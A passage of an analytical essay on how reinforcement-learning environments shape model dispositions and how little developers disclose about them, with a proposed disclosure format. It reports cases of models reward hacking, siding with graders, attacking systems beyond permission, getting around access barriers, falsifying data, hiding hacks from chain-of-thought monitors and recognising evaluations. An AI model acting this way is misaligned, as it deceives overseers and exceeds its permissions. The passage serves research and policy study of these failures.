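Character training mostly concerns conversations between a person and an assistant. A long agentic task, in which a model works with tools for hours, may never raise the issues this training covered. For example, honesty toward a user does not come up if there is no user and the grader reads only a final file. RL would then neither reward nor protect honesty, while rewarding other habits would change the same weights. This is the main reason to expect long agentic RL to weaken earlier influences, and it gets stronger as runs get longer.

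In the clearest measurement across a run, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with the grader as RL went on. That run had no safety training, so it shows what can happen when nothing in RL discourages this.

OpenAI's review of its training runs and Anthropic's test with 80 hackable environments both found that models' conduct got worse even though the models had already been pretrained on a large amount of human text. Neither result shows whether different pretraining would have slowed the decline.

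Tice and colleagues also cite earlier work on "alignment elasticity", which found that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining after further training, and that the effect may grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data. In their own experiment, the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on good examples narrowed from 36 points to 25 after further training. Almost all of this came from improvement in the first model. The second stayed at about 9% with the system prompt, so the good examples had become less necessary rather than lost their influence.

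However, fine-tuning and DPO may be gentler than long RL. They train a model on answers that the developer has chosen or compared, so the model has fewer chances to discover an unintended strategy. A disposition that survives them could still be lost after RL rewards thousands of hacks. The outcome would also depend on the strength of any reference penalty and how often the developer mixes in tasks that reward good conduct.

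Training may not fully determine a model's motivations, either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the original essay should have said more about reflection, meaning a model's own deliberation about what it wants, and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also expects motives to evolve during use as AI systems communicate more, keep memories and influence their own learning. Current models lose coherence over very long contexts, which limits such changes. If these changes become common, comparing only pretraining and RL would leave out a third influence that neither the pretraining text nor the graders fully determine.

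### What a fair comparison would need

To test whether environments are the main influence, researchers would have to vary both pretraining and RL environments in one experiment. They could pretrain two copies of a model on different text about AI, then train each copy separately in two sets of environments, one with sound graders and one with exploitable graders. The architecture, tasks, wording of instructions and amount of RL compute would stay the same. Adding a third factor, whether a model gets character training before RL, would double the number of models from four to eight. Repeating each combination several times would show how much of the difference between models was due to chance.

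Suppose such an experiment produced these rates of misconduct on unfamiliar tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Sound graders | Exploitable graders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 50% |
| With added good examples | 10% | 45% |

Changing the graders moves the rate by 27.5 points on average, and changing the text moves it by 12.5, so the environments look like the main influence. The text has a larger effect when the graders are sound, moving the rate by 20 points, compared with only 5 when they are exploitable. A developer who had already fixed its graders would therefore gain more than the average 12.5 points from changing the text.

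The ranking also depends on how far the researchers vary each factor. Anthropic's set of 80 environments, all of them hackable, is an extreme case, and so is a set of millions of synthetic documents about virtuous AIs. A fair test would vary each factor over the range that developers choose from, or give each the same budget. It would also measure the models at several points during RL, because pretraining might dominate early and the environments late. The measurements should include long tasks where misconduct would give the model an advantage, as well as questions about hypothetical AIs.

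No published experiment described here does all of this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to controlling for compute. It fixed a total compute budget and gave RL 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of it, with the rest going to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Both stages used the same distribution of problems. But the study concerns reasoning, so it doesn't show which stage affects values more.

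Each experiment on dispositions covers part of a design that would vary both pretraining and RL. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text but not the RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the mix of RL tasks from a single starting point. Jose and Stastny came closer to varying both, since they compared how hackable RL affected Llama with and without documents it was given first.

Well-funded outside researchers could run a fuller version of this experiment. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, but the resulting models couldn't do realistic agent work. Researchers could instead add a billion tokens of text at the end of an existing open 70-billion-parameter model's pretraining. By the 6PT estimate, that takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 300 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second. The RL would probably take far more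 compute. The experiment would test only the effect of text added late in pretraining, since every copy of the model would share the same earlier pretraining.

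## What developers publish about their environments

Developers usually publish each new model with a system card, which describes what the model can do and what risks it poses. The newest cards contain detailed tests of how models behave, but very little about the RL environments used to train them. An outsider can therefore see, for example, that a model has become more careful, but not whether the developer trained it on situations like those in the test.

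### What the system cards contain

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only two paragraphs on how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI writes that it used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and used RL to teach the model to reason before answering. The section does not give the number of environments, their domains, their suppliers or any known flaws, and it does not describe the graders. The same section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card at least named broad sources, including the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers.

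In the Astra card's alignment section, OpenAI credits part of the model's better behaviour to changes in its grading during RL, but does not describe the changes. It also says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks.

Even a short statement about training can help readers interpret a test result. In one test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it built no training environments of this kind to target the test. If it had, the result would show only that Astra had learned not to attack in this particular setup.

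The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result from a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra may have suspected that the setting was fake. Or its training may have covered situations closer to OpenAI's test than to AISI's, but the card gives too little detail about the training tasks to check this.

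OpenAI also tested how often agents try to get around a barrier such as an "access denied" error. The rate fell from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19% for Astra. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on it, but it may have trained on similar barriers. If thousands of training tasks penalised getting around access errors, 19% is a mediocre result for a trained skill, but if none did, it is good evidence that a broader disposition carried over.

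Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes its reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew during RL. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, Qwen models hid hacks that the instructions forbade but the grader rewarded, so training on similar tasks may be one cause. Outside researchers can't check whether Astra's environments contained many such tasks.

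Anthropic's cards are similarly brief about training. The table of contents for the Claude Opus 5 card shows that the sections on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on page 10. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz skipped the introduction, which contains these sections, because "as usual" it had not changed. Yet Anthropic had frozen its environments that April and flagged more than 10% of them. Readers can learn little about a particular model from a description that stays the same through such changes.

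The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is organised around test results, such as how the model handles cyberattacks, harmful requests and work as an agent. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that Anthropic has broadened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. That is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but a developer can test how a model handles impossible tasks without ever rewarding it in training for reporting that a task is impossible.

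Anthropic sometimes discloses what it left out of training. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that any skill at cyberattacks probably comes from general ability "rather than targeted training". Mowshowitz reports that the company also avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Both statements describe the mix of training environments, and neither seems to have given rivals anything of value. Developers could make similar statements about conduct, for instance that no office task in training rewarded asking permission.

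The "Model Training" section takes up less than 1% of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It starts on page 8, the next section starts on page 9, and Mowshowitz gives the report's length as 217 pages in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He summarizes the separate 14-page model card as describing the usual data sources and typical methods.

The most informative accounts have appeared outside system cards, in OpenAI's post on goblins and the two companies' reports on the 2026 incidents. Each followed something that had gone wrong in public or was likely to attract attention. Such accounts will therefore mainly cover reward errors with visible effects, and a reward that made a model slightly overconfident might never have a visible effect.

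### What open releases add

Some developers publish much more. Zarov and colleagues describe the mix of environments behind Avalon-M1 in one appendix and their audit for reward hacks in another. Prime Intellect has released Verifiers, a library for building environments, and the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* has a section on the library and on environment design. Barber and Denain point to the company's public bounties for new environments as a rare view of what collections of environments contain. The bounties cover well-known benchmarks, AI research tasks and textbook questions, among other things.

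Public tasks also let outsiders find mistakes that the makers missed. Rajan could audit SWE-smith, and Zhang and colleagues could audit SWE-Gym, because anyone can download these collections and run the tests. Outsiders cannot do the same for the environments used to train Claude or ChatGPT.

A list of tasks doesn't show how much a model practised each one. Zarov and colleagues used automatic curricula that chose environments and tasks during the run, so the mix could change as the model learned. An environment might make up 1% of a collection but a much larger share of the training. A useful disclosure therefore has to report how often the model trained on each kind of task, preferably at several points in the run.

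Avalon-M1 also shows the value of publishing what a reward leaves out. Throughout training, its agents almost always refused harmful actions in safety tests. But in two of three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to a human overseer. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, though they did not run the comparison that would confirm this. Because they published what the reward omitted, others can train a model with a reward for reporting and see whether the decline disappears.

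Open releases are an imperfect guide to commercial models. Avalon-M1, for example, has 120 billion parameters, and its developers describe it as behind the frontier. The environments in open releases may also differ considerably, in their flaws and their mix, from those of a laboratory that buys tasks from dozens of vendors.

### What the law requires

Most laws on AI training came out of disputes about copyright and privacy or concern about catastrophic harm. Neither kind of law fits reinforcement learning environments well.

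The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template has fields for public datasets, licensed and private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but none for environments or graders. Developers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates, and that term could cover the attempts a model produces during RL.

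OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 show how little the form brings out:

| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for RL | No separate entry | "Prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" |
| Private suppliers | Not named | Not named |
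| Tasks made to order | Vendors and experienced professionals helped create data on knowledge work | No separate entry |
| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Types of model only |
| Graders | No entry | No entry |

The row on synthetic data is the most useful for studying dispositions, since training text may have carried the goblin habit from one model to the next. The Astra summary shows that text from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which both had the habit, was used to train their successor, although OpenAI has said it filtered out creature words. Anthropic's summary doesn't let readers trace a habit this way.

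OpenAI also states that its data disclosures apply to every later release in Astra's lifecycle. This could allow the company to run more RL in new environments and release the result under the same summary.

Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act also require developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, which covers the training process, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That phrase describes a reward well, so an official could reasonably ask how a developer grades its agents. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but the public does not see it. The Act also does not specify how much detail to give about graders, so a developer might meet the requirement with a general account of its methods.

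AB 2013, one of two relevant California laws, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A collection of written tasks probably counts as a dataset under this law. A grader or a simulated payroll system is less clearly covered, because it produces scores or responses during training and is not a set of examples.

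The other California law, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks from frontier models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. None of these duties is specifically about environments. The incident rules would not cover most reward errors, since a grader that trains a model to oversell its work does not by itself cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach.

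Illinois will require audits from 2028. These could reveal more than any published summary if the auditors can inspect training tasks and run the graders. If they see only policies and test results, they will learn that a developer has a procedure for checking environments, but not how many faulty environments pass it.

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can be far more open than most are, although IBM has less to lose than the companies competing to build the strongest model.

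### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator could inspect environments that a developer doesn't want to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much the evaluators learn about dispositions will depend on whether they get access to training records as well as models.

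Evaluators have had much narrower access to recent releases. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days through an API, which lets outside software send a model tasks and receive its answers. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR studied whether the model might speed up AI research and did not assess the model's alignment.

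Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with access to its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought included a statement that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

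As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of a good disposition, which is a strong reason to give evaluators access to environments. Training records avoid this problem because a model can't change which of its past attempts earned reward. But the same rewards can produce different motives, so an evaluator would still need to compare the records with the model's behaviour.

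An evaluator with access to environments could draw a random sample of tasks, test the graders against an attacker and read some of the attempts that passed. Unlike tests through an API, these checks would help answer the question METR raised after the Hugging Face attack about whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

### Why developers keep environments private

Barber and Denain describe the market as largely "behind closed doors". The main reason for secrecy is competition. A detailed description of a laboratory's mix of environments would reveal which skills it is working on and roughly how much it is investing in each. A laboratory that has paid extra for an exclusive set of tasks also has good reason not to describe them.

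This argument is persuasive for individual tasks but much less so for broad categories. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI itself advertised Astra's "targeted training for professional environments". Vendors that sell to several laboratories already know a lot about what each one wants. A rival could still learn from exact percentages that a company had, for example, doubled its work on finance, so a developer might reasonably publish ranges or wait a few months.

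Publishing tasks can also make them useless. Once a task and its solution are online, they can end up in the pretraining data of later models, which may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Any safety test built from the same material would lose its value too. Publishing statistics about the tasks doesn't carry this risk. A developer could also release tasks it no longer uses, since many are dropped from training once a model usually passes them.

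One objection to publishing details about graders and their flaws is that models could learn to exploit them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a second model to review their actions. They spent days trying to satisfy this imagined reviewer and looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Published details about grading can therefore affect what agents do, even when the details don't match the grader in use.

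A developer can reduce this risk by fixing a flaw before describing it, as software companies often do with security holes. It can also report the type of flaw without the steps for exploiting it. Zarov and colleagues, for example, counted flaws by type, so readers can learn how common each problem was but not how to exploit any one environment. Secrecy also offers less protection than it seems to, because a model in training can discover flaws by itself over thousands of attempts.

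Openness could help people with bad intentions or speed up risky research. Zarov and colleagues considered these risks before publishing their method for training teams of agents. They judged that letting more researchers outside the leading laboratories study such teams would make AI safer on balance, but reserved the right to change their minds. Their argument depends partly on their model being well behind the frontier, so it is a weaker argument for a frontier laboratory publishing all its environments.

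Legal caution may also discourage developers from describing their environments. Many office environments imitate commercial software, and some companies don't want agents using their products. Barber and Denain note that Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. A developer might not want to disclose that it trained a model on a copy of such a site, though none has given this as a reason.

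### A minimum disclosure

None of these reasons rules out a short statistical account of a training run. Four kinds of information would let an outsider check many claims about a model's dispositions without seeing a single task:

- The mix by domain, measured by how much each domain contributed to the updates.
- The number of tasks audited in each domain, how the developer chose them, and which attacker it used.
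- Known reward errors, with the type of error, how long it lasted and what the developer did about it.
- Important kinds of conduct that the graders never rewarded.

The invented example below covers most of this. "Share of updates" means the share of training rollouts that came from groups with mixed scores and so could change the model.

| Domain | Share of updates | Tasks audited at random | Tasks the attacker exploited | Reward for reporting that a task is impossible |
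|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 400 | 24 (6%) | Never |
| Office work | 30% | 300 | 6 (2%) | Never |
| Web research | 15% | 200 | 10 (5%) | In some tasks |
| Conversations about conduct | 5% | 100 | 0 | Often |

A reader can estimate from this how much of the training came from exploitable tasks. If exploitable tasks contributed as much to the updates as other tasks in the same domain, the total is

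0.50 × 6% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 0% = 4.35%

The true share could be higher, because a hard task may produce mixed scores only when the model finds an exploit. It could also be lower if the model in training rarely found the exploits that the attacker did. Rajan's advice to name the attacker and repeat the audit applies here too.

The zero in the last row doesn't mean that the conversations had no flaws. If an auditor checks n random tasks and finds none that are exploitable, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

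1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an auditor tries to exploit 100 random tasks and never succeeds, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all the tasks are exploitable. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one task in 1,000 is exploitable, the auditor would need to try about 3,000 random tasks without exploiting any. Checks that a developer makes only after a monitor raises an alarm can't support this kind of estimate, because they don't cover a random sample.

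The last column would let outsiders predict how a model will behave. In this example, a model that learned narrowly from its rewards should be more likely to keep working on an impossible task, or claim to have solved it, in coding than in research. An evaluator could test this by writing new tasks of both kinds. If the model reported that tasks were impossible equally often in both, honest reporting might have spread to coding from web research or conversations, or it might have come from pretraining. Without the column, the result would be much harder to interpret.

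Anthropic's account of the honesty reward that backfired in Claude Mythos Preview is close to what an entry on a reward error should contain, since it covers the error, its effect and the remedy. Developers could describe other reward errors in as much detail without revealing how any grader worked. Given the experiments with inoculation prompting, each entry could also state whether the task had forbidden the rewarded behaviour, permitted it or not mentioned it.

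An outsider would still have to trust the developer's figures. An evaluator embedded in the company could check them by choosing the sample and repeating part of the audit. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its task list when the training run ended, to show that it had not removed embarrassing tasks before the audit. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. The evaluator could confirm that the list matched the hash, and the public would learn nothing about the tasks.

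Such reports would give developers an incentive to make their environments look better than they are. A developer might choose a weak attacker, or define a domain so broadly that the average hid a cluster of bad tasks. Common definitions would help, as would letting the evaluator pick the attacker.

The largest laboratories should need only modest effort to collect this information, because they already have much of it. OpenAI reviewed millions of past rollouts after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic knows which environments it withdrew in April 2026. Anthropic could make its April figure more useful by stating how much training the flagged environments had already influenced.
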